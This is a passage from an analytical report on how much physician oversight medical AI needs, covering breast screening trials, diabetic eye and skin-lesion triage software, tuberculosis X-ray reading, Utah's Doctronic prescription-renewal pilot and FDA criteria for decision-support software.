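Other signals may work better than an AI's own confidence. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial with 72 physicians in which half of ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations contained planted errors. Some physicians also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's usual accuracy and, for each case, a green, amber or red light based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who saw only the recommendations. The trial tested the reminder and the light together, so it is unclear how much the light contributed. Planted errors are also probably easier for other models to catch than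 natural ones, because models tend to make similar mistakes. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 written cases in which models' errors differed more from physicians' errors than from those of other models.

Amoei and colleagues would also send a physician any case in which the AI gives different answers when asked twice, cites a source that does not support its claim or agrees with a dangerous assumption. A physician would also review rare, unusual or urgent cases, whatever the AI's confidence. They prefer this to reviewing a fixed share of cases, though they have not yet compared the two. A clinic would still need a random sample to learn how many errors lie among the cases that no rule picked out.

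A clinic would probably combine such signals with fixed rules, such as sending every patient with urinary symptoms and a fever to a physician, because the rules do not depend on the AI's estimate of its own uncertainty.

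## Medical images read by AI with fewer physicians or none

Physicians have handed over image reading to software for longer than any other work, and it is also the area where researchers have best recorded patient outcomes. Some screening programmes already use AI to determine how many physicians look at an image, while others use it to clear patients without any physician looking at their images.

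### Breast screening with one radiologist instead of two

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could decide which mammograms need both. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1–9, and two read those scoring 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. The software also helped the radiologists spot suspicious areas.

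The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that were diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last round. These cancers matter most if a radiologist looks less carefully. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the final results. The detection rates come from a review, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

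| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI group had 44% less reading to do. Double reading takes 200 readings per 100 women. If 90 of them need one reader and 10 need two, the total falls to 110, a 45% reduction.

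ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reported that AI reduced cancer diagnoses in the following years by 12%. That is too strong, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI was no worse, with a non-inferiority margin of 20%, and it passed by two percentage points. The interval cancers in the AI group did include fewer invasive ones (75 against 89) and fewer large or advanced ones (38 against 48), which is encouraging, though Gommers and colleagues present these counts only as descriptions.

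The gain in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Only interval cancers count as missed, so sensitivity rises with every extra cancer found at screening, including any that would never have harmed the woman. AI-supported screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore probably have been found after the two years of follow-up, or never. Some women with these cancers benefited from earlier treatment and others may have had treatment they did not need, but the trial does not show how many there were of each.

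Results from routine screening are similar. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that after Denmark's national programme introduced AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens, false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and radiologists had a third less reading. A German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, and about the same share of women were called back in each group. Neither programme assigned women at random, so differences between the groups could explain part of the improvement.

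### From one reader to none

At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial supports removing the second physician but not the first. If AI cleared the lowest-scoring half of mammograms and the rest followed the MASAI rule, radiologist readings per 100 women would fall from 110 to about 60.

The evidence for this step is thinner. A review, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, describes a 2023 simulation of roughly this rule. The AI cleared every examination that scored 3 or less, and two radiologists read the rest. The researchers chose that limit in advance because it would exclude about half of the examinations. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish trial, AI alone found 98% as many cancers as two radiologists did, with a confidence interval of 93% to 104%. But radiologists also read all of those mammograms, so no woman was cleared by AI alone.

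The cut-off would have to be low. In Norwegian screening data, the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. If a programme had let the AI clear everything below 10, about one in eight of these cancers would have gone unread by a radiologist. A newer version gave the top score to 93.5%, which would halve the number left unread. A software update can therefore change how many cancers go unread even if the cut-off stays the same.

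A threshold can also become unsuitable when a hospital changes nothing. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography AI on 115,973 old mammograms from five NHS screening services. The AI found 54.1% of cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first radiologist. Both figures are lower than MASAI's because the researchers also counted cancers that appeared long after the screen, over 39 months of follow-up. They then connected the AI to live systems at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care, and had to reset the threshold because the new images differed too much from the old ones. If the AI had been clearing women by itself from the first day, it would have used the wrong threshold.

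### Diabetic eye disease

In 2018 IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, became the first system that the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis by itself. Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina for years before a person notices any loss of sight, so people with diabetes need regular checks, and many never get them. A clinic staff member photographs both eyes, and the software checks the photographs for this damage. The clinic refers the patient to an eye specialist if the software finds more than mild disease or if the photographs are unusable. Other patients come back in a year.

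The trial supporting the authorisation enrolled 900 people at ten American primary care sites and compared the software with a specialist reading centre that had more detailed images. Specificity was 91% and sensitivity was 87%, meaning the software missed about one in eight people with more than mild disease. That error rate would be indefensible for heart attacks, but it is easier to accept here because the disease usually advances slowly, patients are tested again in twelve months, and many would realistically get no test otherwise.

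The later ACCESS trial randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes, aged 8 to 21, either to an AI eye test at their diabetes clinic or to the usual referral to an eye specialist. Within six months, everyone in the AI group had been tested, compared with 22% of the others. Of the 25 whose AI result was abnormal, 16 went on to see a specialist. This attendance rate was much higher than the other group's, but nine young people with a known abnormality still went unexamined. The AI had flagged them correctly, but that could not protect their eyes until someone got them to an appointment. The trial measured only attendance, because measuring the effect on eyesight would take many years and far more patients.

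The FDA has since cleared competing systems, including EyeArt and AEYE-DS. All of them screen only for diabetic eye disease. A patient with a negative result could still have glaucoma, which an optometrist might have noticed.

### Skin lesions discharged without a dermatologist

GPs in England urgently refer more than 650,000 people a year for suspected skin cancer, and only about 6% of them have it. DERM, made by the London company Skin Analytics, sorts these referrals. A trained member of staff photographs the lesion with a smartphone and a magnifying lens, and DERM assigns it to one of seven categories, from melanoma to benign. If a lesion has features of more than one category, DERM assigns it to the more serious one. A dermatologist reviews every case that DERM labels as cancer or pre-cancer. When DERM labels the lesion benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway with advice to come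 back if it changes, and a dermatologist may not have seen it.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on what to pay for, had at first recommended only more research. Its final guidance, NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), allows hospitals to use DERM for three years while they collect evidence. The main conditions are:

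- a healthcare professional reviews the result for anyone with black or brown skin
- hospitals monitor DERM's accuracy regularly, under a national governance framework
- the company confirms every year that the evidence is being collected, and NICE may withdraw the guidance if it isn't

NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* adds that patients must give informed consent. It also suggests that a hospital new to DERM consider having a clinician check DERM's results at first, and move to autonomous use once there is "local confidence". It does not define local confidence, so hospitals might apply different standards, such as a thousand checked cases or a month without problems. NICE last reviewed its guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged.

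Twenty-five NHS trusts (the organisations that run hospitals) already use DERM, and all 18 trusts in South East England began introducing it in autumn 2026, according to *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company expects the region to discharge up to a third of urgent referrals before a first appointment, though it says up to 40% elsewhere in the same announcement.

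Skin Analytics says that DERM finds about 98% of skin cancers and is right 99.5% of the time when it rules cancer out. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a hospital that discharged every urgent referral unseen would be right 94% of the time. DERM's figure would still mean 5 missed cancers per 1,000 people discharged instead of 60. A 2024 report by the consultancy Edge Health, written for an NHS England programme, found that dermatologists who ruled out melanoma face to face were right 98.9% of the time and DERM 99.8%. At those rates, dermatologists would wrongly reassure 11 of every 1,000 people they cleared, and DERM 2.

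NICE's committee was less sure. It found no evidence that DERM misses more cancers than dermatologists do, but neither of the two studies comparing them was designed to show equivalence. In one, DERM caught 94% of cancers and dermatologists working from photographs caught 97%. In the other, DERM caught 96% and dermatologists who saw the patient caught 93.8%, but DERM correctly cleared only 45% of the harmless lesions, compared with 77.4% for the dermatologists. An AI set to be this cautious saves fewer appointments than a good dermatologist would, but a hospital may not have a dermatologist available, and at least ten trusts had none, according to a 2021 national report.

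### What dermatologists found among DERM's discharges

*Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) reports on the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at an NHS trust in the north-west of England. The trust had a dermatologist check the images remotely before any discharge. Excluding images that DERM could not read, dermatologists checked 311 lesions. They agreed to discharge 231 and sent 80 patients to a clinic. Four of the 80 had a cancer that DERM had classified as benign. One was a squamous cell carcinoma, which can spread, and three were basal cell carcinomas, which rarely do.

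So the check found one cancer for every 20 people it sent to a clinic. Most people would probably think that worth a dermatologist's time. The yield may be lower elsewhere. NICE cites two other trusts where reviewers overturned 40–50% of DERM's proposed discharges, and an estimate that review would raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%. Suppose 60 of 1,000 referred patients have cancer and DERM would discharge 300 of the 1,000. Review would catch about two more cancers and send 120 to 150 more people to a dermatologist, or roughly 65 to 85 for each extra cancer caught. The extra appointments matter more than the money, since a remote check by NHS staff adds only £8.20 to a £30 assessment.

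If DERM would have discharged all 311 lesions, the four cancers amount to an error rate of 1.3%, more than double the company's 0.5%. But with so few cases, the true rate could be from about 0.4% to 3.3%, so the two figures are compatible. Both may also be too low, because dermatologists do not usually biopsy a lesion they think is harmless. A cancer among the 231 would be found only if the patient came back.

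This problem is general to AI that discharges patients, because nobody applies the reference test to the people it clears, who are the only ones for whom it acts alone. Once a trust stops checking the AI's discharges, it also loses its main evidence of what the AI misses. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies* asks for data from autonomous use as well, including costs, workload and time to diagnosis. Checking a random sample of discharges and searching cancer registries for people DERM had cleared would provide more evidence about safety.

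Earnshaw and colleagues conclude that removing human review may be premature. Their study also shows that an AI can be useful for triage but poor at diagnosis. Among 318 lesions that dermatologists later biopsied, DERM had named the exact diagnosis in 28.6% and the dermatologists in 61.6%. Yet DERM recognised 95.3% of the cancers among these lesions as cancer, while dermatologists listed cancer as their first diagnosis for 88.5%. This last comparison slightly favours DERM, because the dermatologists had been suspicious enough of all the lesions to biopsy them.

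DERM labelled three more cancers, including an invasive melanoma, as actinic keratosis, a type of sun damage that can become cancerous. This did not harm the patients because the trust sends everyone with that label to a dermatologist. A trust using the same software with the same accuracy would have diagnosed the melanoma later if it gave keratoses low priority.

The rule on black and brown skin is similarly cautious because there is little evidence on how well the AI performs for these groups. One of the two comparative studies included no people with black skin, and in the other they made up 1% of participants. The company's more recent data showed no missed cancers in people with brown or black skin, but the numbers were small. A human check is a sensible precaution, but it is weaker than it sounds, since the company told NICE that healthcare professionals are also less accurate at assessing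 lesions in these groups.

### Tuberculosis and normal chest X-rays

In 2021 the World Health Organization said software could replace human readers of digital chest X-rays in screening for tuberculosis among people aged 15 or over. Many of the countries with the most tuberculosis have few radiologists, so without software, X-rays often would not be read promptly. The software gives each X-ray a score, and people whose X-rays score above a threshold have their sputum tested for the bacteria. The recommendation was conditional and based mainly on studies of accuracy, not on whether patients lived longer.

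Each programme has to choose its own threshold, and the WHO's research partners published a toolkit later in 2021 to help them do this. Suppose a programme X-rays 10,000 people, of whom 100 have tuberculosis, and the software just meets the WHO's minimum targets for a triage test, 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. It would send 90 people with tuberculosis and 2,970 without it for a sputum test, or 33 people without the disease for each person with it. A programme with plenty of test cartridges might accept that, but one with few would have to raise the threshold and miss more people with tuberculosis. Old lung scars, which are common in some places and rare in others, also change what a given score means.

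The software's narrow scope is a disadvantage here too. A radiologist checking the same X-ray for tuberculosis might also notice a tumour or an enlarged heart. The WHO's recommendation covers only tuberculosis.

Reporting a chest X-ray as normal is harder than checking it for one disease, because the AI has to rule out every abnormality. Danish researchers tested how many X-rays a commercial system could safely report without a radiologist, using X-rays from 1,529 patients taken in 2020. With a very cautious threshold, the AI flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays and missed only one of the 446 with a critical finding. But it cleared only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, so radiologists would still have had to read 92% of the full set. The study was retrospective, so it didn't measure how relying on the AI would have affected patients.

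### The conditions that made narrow delegation work

| Task | What the AI decides | When a physician looks |
|---|---|---|
| Mammograms (MASAI) | Whether one radiologist or two should read the image | Always |
| Diabetic eye disease | Whether the patient has more than mild disease | After a positive result or an unusable image |
| Skin lesions (DERM) | Whether the lesion is benign | When DERM suspects cancer or pre-cancer, or when local or national rules require a check |
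| Tuberculosis | Whether the patient needs a sputum test | Usually only after a positive test, and often another clinician does it |
| Normal chest X-rays | Whether the film is clearly normal | Whenever the AI is not almost certain |

Each AI is used for one question with very few possible answers. Staff take a standard image in a standard way, and software or staff can reject it if it is blurred or shows the wrong thing. About a quarter of lesions on the urgent skin pathway are ineligible for DERM, for example because they are under a nail or covered by hair. A reference test such as a biopsy or a sputum test can show whether the AI was right, at least for positives. Developers can set a cautious threshold because a false alarm leads only to a further test or an appointment. A physician or another clinician is ready to take over the patients whom the AI flags.

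Two more conditions are less obvious. A missed case can usually be caught later, because the patient returns for the next screen or notices the lesion growing. A person or a programme has also decided what to look for before the AI is used. DERM's patients have already seen a GP, who identified the lesion as the problem and was worried about cancer. Patients who have an AI eye test have already been diagnosed with diabetes. Physicians have therefore withdrawn from the middle of the process, while other people still handle the beginning and end.

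Some of these conditions hold for a woman who contacts a clinic with burning urination and a mild fever. Whether she needs to see someone today is a fairly narrow question, although the answer depends on dozens of possible diseases. A developer can set the threshold cautiously, and a clinic can keep a physician available for the patients the AI refers. A urine culture can also serve as a reference test in her case.

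Her case differs most in its input. An image contains whatever the camera recorded, but a conversation contains only what the patient volunteers or the AI asks about. A blurred photograph is easy to recognize, but a history may give no sign that the patient left out a fever. Other patients' cases meet fewer of the conditions. There is often no reference test for vague stomach pain, and a clinic that misses a heart attack may not get a chance to correct the mistake.

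Caution also sends more normal cases to physicians when an AI must rule out many conditions. The chest X-ray system had to rule out every abnormality, and at a threshold that caught nearly all of them, it could clear only about a quarter of normal X-rays. A chatbot that had to rule out every emergency with similar certainty might likewise send most healthy callers to a physician.

### Whether a conversation can be fenced in

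Developers can reply that an AI's task can be narrowed by design. DERM's makers and the NHS narrowed its task by excluding children, large or ulcerated lesions, patients with four or more lesions, and parts of the body where it had not been shown to work. A clinic could do the same for conversations by letting an AI act alone only for women aged 18 to 64 who have burning urination and no fever, back pain, pregnancy or recent infection. The AI would have to ask every question in fixed words and send the patient to a clinician if any answer was missing or contradictory. Pharmacists in England already treat simple bladder infections under a written protocol of this kind.

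This argument is good and probably holds for some common complaints. Fixed questions would solve much of the input problem, since a patient who would never volunteer that her back hurts may well say so when asked.

But someone has to decide which patients the AI may handle. For DERM, a GP has done this. A chatbot that assigns a patient to the bladder protocol makes a diagnostic judgement before the protocol's safeguards apply. The patient's stated reason for the visit can mislead the chatbot, as it would have for two patients in the Boston study of AMIE. A clinic can reduce this risk by sorting patients by symptom instead of suspected disease and by asking everyone whether anything else is wrong, though it would have to test how often the sorting fails.

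Restricting the AI to certain complaints and eligible patients also limits how much physician time it saves. Suppose a clinic writes ten protocols, each for a complaint that accounts for 3% of its patients, and a quarter of those patients fail the entry questions, just as a quarter of skin lesions are ineligible for DERM. The AI would then handle about 22% of the clinic's patients alone. That would be a real help to a crowded clinic, but it would not substitute for a physician in a district that has none.

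The NHS is meanwhile trying AI on the broader task of triage. *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul* (Stan, 2026) reports that the app will use AI to direct people to a GP, a pharmacy or an emergency department, and that the NHS plans to reach 200,000 people in the first year. Health leaders have questioned the evidence behind the plan, and the first year could supply some. If the NHS traced all 200,000 people and found that none had come to serious harm because of the advice, the true rate of such harm would be unlikely to exceed about 1.5 in 100,000. To trace them, the NHS would have to link the app's advice to hospital and death records, as a cancer screening programme does when it counts the cancers it missed.

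## Utah's plan to withdraw physician review in stages

Utah has put in writing when physicians may stop approving an AI's decisions one at a time. Since January 2026, people there have been able to renew some prescriptions through a chatbot made by Doctronic, a health technology company. Under the state's plan, physicians first approve renewals before they are released, then review them afterwards, and finally review only a sample. The chatbot is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose, and it does not diagnose, so the pilot is only indirect evidence about triage and routine diagnosis. But the plan applies to a real service, and the state has published some of the results.

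The pilot runs under a "regulatory sandbox", which lets a state office and the relevant regulator set aside particular rules for a limited time to test a product. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*. Although it is titled a draft, the office, the state's licensing division and Doctronic all signed it in October 2025.

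### What the AI may renew and when it must stop

A renewal costs the patient $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026). Under the agreement, the patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national source of pharmacy records. It then asks what the medicine is for, whether it works and what else the patient takes. It also asks about side effects, allergies and recent changes in health, and whether the patient has had the blood tests the drug requires. If the answers fit the guidelines, the AI can renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days.

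Even a renewal can depend on a diagnosis. Suppose the woman with burning urination has an old prescription for phenazopyridine, which is on Doctronic's list. The drug eases the burning but does not treat an infection. The AI would have to recognize from her answers that she needs a diagnosis rather than a refill.

The original list had 192 drugs in nine classes, including medicines for blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma. The agreement excludes controlled substances. According to a later state memorandum, the list also leaves out injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, though the last exclusion is doubtful. The state has since removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and a headache medicine containing butalbital.

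The AI must pass a request to a physician if:

- Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule
- the information it receives conflicts
- the case falls outside the guidelines or is too complex
- the patient's condition suggests that the medicine may be causing a complication

Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can send any renewal back to one. The agreement refers to "predetermined safety thresholds" for complexity but does not state them, so an outsider cannot tell how complicated a case has to be before it goes to a physician.

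### The three phases

| Phase | Renewals covered | What a physician does |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Approves each one before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Reviews each one after it has gone to the pharmacy |
| Three | All later ones | Handles escalated cases and checks a sample of 5–10% each month |

On the A0 to A4 scale, phase one is A2 and phases two and three are A3. Individual patients lose most of their protection at the start of phase two, when a physician can no longer stop a bad renewal before the pharmacy receives it. In phase three, at least nine in ten of the renewals the AI completes would never reach a physician.

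The agreement at first counted 250 patients across the whole service, so 250 people renewing statins and allergy tablets could have ended physician approval of blood thinner renewals. The state now requires 250 filled prescriptions for each group of medicines, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy must approve the move to phase two, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. If the groups are the nine classes in the agreement, physicians will approve at least 2,250 renewals before every group reaches phase two.

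If a group reached 250 renewals without a serious error, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 1.2%, by the 3/n rule. The groups are also broad. The cardiovascular group has about 40 drugs, from common cholesterol tablets to sacubitril-valsartan, a heart failure medicine that needs closer monitoring. A group could reach 250 renewals with very few of them for its riskiest drugs.

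The number of cases is also the only numerical test in the signed agreement, which lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no passing scores. The office has said that pilots ordinarily must meet a numeric agreement rate before physician review is reduced, but no figure has been published for Doctronic, so outsiders cannot check whether its results support a decision to move to the next stage.

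One phase-one measure is the share of eligible requests that the AI approves. This is useful for judging how much work the AI saves, but a higher share is not necessarily safer.

### What physicians thought of the AI's recommendations

Doctronic's application relied on a study that several of its staff helped to write, covering 500 urgent care consultations by video or phone. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. These results have little bearing on renewals, where the usual danger is that a patient's health has changed since a clinician first prescribed the drug.

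Physicians were approving every renewal in January, although Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that month that an AI was prescribing with "no doctor required". About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's updates page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. An outside security test found possible weaknesses that deliberate misuse could exploit, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users much less likely.

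The state then released results for the first five months, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and thought 69% of the escalations were appropriate. For every 1,000 requests, that gives:

| AI's decision | Requests | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
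|---|---|---|---|
| Renew | 720 | 655 | 65, wanting more information first |
| Pass to a physician | 280 | 193 | 87, finding the AI too cautious |

The 87 needless escalations took some physician time but put nobody at risk. The 65 disputed renewals matter more, because from phase two onwards the AI would send them to a pharmacy before anyone asked for the missing information. Some of them would have been safe anyway. A physician may want a recent blood test before a renewal that would turn out to be harmless, and reviewers can be wrong, as many of the edits to AMIE's diagnoses were. But the 91% could also be too high, because the physicians judged each case on the information the AI had gathered and might not have noticed if it had failed to ask about a new symptom.

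Doctronic has publicly claimed a higher rate of agreement with physicians, 97%, and no adverse events. Nonalgorithmic reports the 97% without showing how it was calculated, and it does not follow from the state's percentages. Across both kinds of decision, physicians agreed with the AI in about 85% of cases. The company may have treated some requests for more information as agreement, or counted only disagreements that a second physician confirmed. Until Doctronic publishes its method, the state's 91% is the better figure for recommended renewals.

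### The figures to September

Later data from Doctronic's reports to the state are less encouraging. The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained the reports, and the public radio station KUER published the findings on 22 October. According to Nonalgorithmic's account of the findings, patients made 2,317 requests from January to September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals that physicians reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and there were safety concerns.

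The service completed fewer than 600 renewals, which is at most 26% of requests and far below the 72% in the state's summary. The two percentages may have different denominators, since many people may have given up, failed the identity check or asked for a drug that isn't on the list before the AI reached a recommendation. Whatever the reason, the service has so far saved physicians little work, especially since they were still checking its renewals.

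How serious the 13 cases are depends on how many renewals the physicians reviewed. If they reviewed about 600, the rate is about 2%. If the AI recommended renewal for 72% of all 2,317 requests and physicians reviewed every recommendation, the rate is about 0.8%. At those rates, two physicians would object on safety grounds to roughly 8 to 22 of every 1,000 renewals in phase three, and a 10% sample would include one or two.

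The pilot's measures can't show whether that is worse than ordinary care, because they compare the AI with its reviewers, not with physicians in a busy clinic. Those physicians also renew prescriptions in a hurry, and two careful reviewers would surely object to some of their renewals. The pilot could test this fairly easily by mixing physicians' own renewals into the cases without telling the reviewers which were which.

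The state has only recently begun to check Doctronic's figures, using ten volunteer clinicians instead of an official auditor. Outside evaluators approved by the office will also have to vet new proposals.

### Which phase the pilot is in

Perrone (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, that physicians were still reviewing every refill in early July and that Doctronic expected to automate the process soon. It is unclear whether the state has since moved any group to phase two. At most two of the nine groups can have reached the required 250 renewals by the end of September, because fewer than 600 had been completed in total, assuming that these are the renewals that count. At that pace, it would take almost three years for all nine to qualify, even if patients' requests were spread evenly across the groups.

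The first year of the agreement ended in October 2026, and the state had to decide whether to continue past that. In mid-November, Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available.

### The licensing board's call for suspension

Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the pilot only after it had started. It then wrote to the state, asking it to suspend the pilot immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Perrone places the letter in March, but it is dated 20 April. The confusion may come from the board's March meeting, where the director of the AI office explained the pilot.

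Eleven of the board's 14 members signed. They argued that every refill requires a new clinical judgement about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. A patient who keeps renewing without one could spend months or years on a treatment that no longer suits them. Alan Smith, the board's chair, has said he often finds that a patient's history has changed when he sees them after six months.

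The state refused a day later. The two officials responsible wrote in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot was already safe because a physician reviewed every decision in phase one. They also pointed out that practising clinicians had vetted the plan, that patients must still see a clinician regularly, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks.

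This reasonably answered the demand for immediate suspension, but not the board's main objection. If each refill needs a physician's judgement, the problem begins in phase two, when the phase-one safeguard no longer applies. The board's argument would also count against some refills by physicians, who do not always make the careful reassessment it describes. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026) took a milder position, asking the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

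Doctronic's case rests on the harm done when people go without their medicines. Its co-founder Matt Pavelle said this causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the US, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. That estimate covers every reason for not taking a medicine, including cost, side effects and forgetting, but easier renewals can help only people whose prescriptions have lapsed. Three months into the pilot, the state had no robust evidence of benefit.

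### Blood tests the AI does not see

The disagreement is sharpest over medical records. Surescripts can show that a patient collected a drug, but not that her kidneys have since begun to fail. In a 6 May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain the patient's full health record, which might include laboratory results, blood pressure readings and new diagnoses.

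The office noted that much ordinary prescribing happens without this information. Pharmacists in most states can give an emergency refill from dispensing records alone, online clinics renew drugs for patients they have never met, and covering physicians often approve refills from a queue with little review. But the office conceded that emergency physicians can examine patients, that local pharmacists may know them, and that missing information matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot is meant for.

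The office considered three options. Doctronic could refuse to renew unless it had the record or the patient accepted a free video visit with a clinician. It could recommend these steps but let patients decline, in which case it would record why. Or it could change nothing. The office chose the second option, partly because about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a strict rule could shut out the people the pilot might help most.

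Access is a good reason for hesitating, but the office's other reasons are weaker. It argued that the list already excluded the drugs for which records matter most, but the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug, and sacubitril-valsartan, which both require blood tests for safe use. The same memorandum proposed that patients on certain blood thinners have current laboratory results on file, and that those on chlorthalidone, a blood-pressure drug, have a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. The office also relied on physicians reviewing every renewal, a safeguard the plan is designed to remove.

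Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues objected in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August that "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see", as quoted by Nonalgorithmic. They found nothing in the public materials to show that the AI has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes.

They are right about test results but less right about missed tests, because the AI asks whether patients have had their blood tests. The need for new laboratory work was one reason it escalated cases in the first five months. But a man taking sacubitril-valsartan might have had his test last week without being told that his potassium is dangerously high. If he feels well and truthfully says he had the test, no escalation rule would stop the renewal, however cautious its threshold. A reviewing physician who saw only the same screen would miss the problem too, so extending phase one would not help unless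 the physician could open the patient's record.

The memorandum's other proposals would require physician involvement at fixed times. Patients on the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel would answer questions about bleeding before each refill, see a physician at about 90 days and have a physician review twice a year after that. People on long-term prednisone, a steroid, would see a physician at 60 days and then every three months. These rules are promising because they do not depend on the AI detecting a problem. The office's later summary of contract changes mentions the two removed drugs and the new counting rule, but none of these visits.

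### The physician named on the prescription

A licensed physician's name appears on every renewal, even if that physician never reads the case. The state's *Frequently Asked Questions* present this as a safeguard and call the licensing standards for those physicians "untouched". But in the signed agreement, the licensing division promises not to discipline a physician for unprofessional conduct if the physician's only role in a renewal is as named prescriber, with no direct contact with the patient. Patients can still sue, but the name alone does not mean that anyone has thought about the case, which Parsons and Rodman think accountability requires.

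### From refills to acne

In October 2026, Utah went beyond refills and announced a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health diagnoses mild acne and recommends creams from an approved list. KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reported that physicians must still review every case. The office says its pilots move out of supervision "on evidence, not on schedule".

Acne is a sensible place to begin because the problem is visible, a wrong answer rarely does lasting damage, and the patient can see whether the cream is working. For the same reasons, a good record with acne would be weak grounds for letting an AI handle a fever alone.

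## Who sets the level of oversight, and who answers for harm

Utah is unusual in having one office that decides when physicians may stop approving an AI's decisions. Elsewhere in the United States, several parties share this authority. The FDA can keep a product off the market, a state can reserve prescribing for licensed people, and a hospital can require a physician's signature even if the FDA and the state do not. Because any of them can require a physician's involvement, ending it usually takes the agreement of all of them.

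| Party | Power over physician involvement | What it knows best | Interest that may bias it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Can demand evidence before a company sells a device | Developers' test results | The public notices a harmful approval more than a harmful delay |
| State legislatures | Define who may diagnose and prescribe | Where residents lack care | Lobbying, and the wish to attract companies |
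| Medical licensing boards | License and discipline physicians | Complaints about physicians | Many members are physicians |
| Hospitals and clinics | Decide who reviews what, and when | Their own patients and staff | Lower staff costs, fewer lawsuits |
| Insurers | Decide which care to pay for | Claims from many patients | Cheaper care |
| Developers | Set the AI's thresholds and handover rules | How the AI fails in tests | Sales, and leaving liability with others |
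| Professional associations | Lobby and write guidance | Members' experience | Members' work and legal exposure |
| Patients | Can refuse the AI, ask for a physician or sue | Their symptoms and goals | May prefer a fast answer, and cannot see error rates |

### When software needs FDA review

The FDA regulates products and not the practice of medicine, so it does not tell a clinic when a physician must read a chart. But under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, the physician's role helps determine whether the FDA regulates a piece of software at all. The FDA (2026) explained the test in guidance that it reissued on 29 January. Decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four criteria:

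- it does not analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from a laboratory instrument or sensor
- it displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines
- it supports a health care professional, or makes recommendations to one, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment
- it lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software

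Suppose a program reads the symptoms and urine result of the woman with burning urination, then shows a physician a ranked list of causes with its reasons. It could meet all four criteria, and a company could sell it without FDA review. If the program gave its answer to the woman instead, it would fail the third criterion because she is not a health care professional. The FDA would treat it as a device if its maker intended it for diagnosis, although the agency chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk software.

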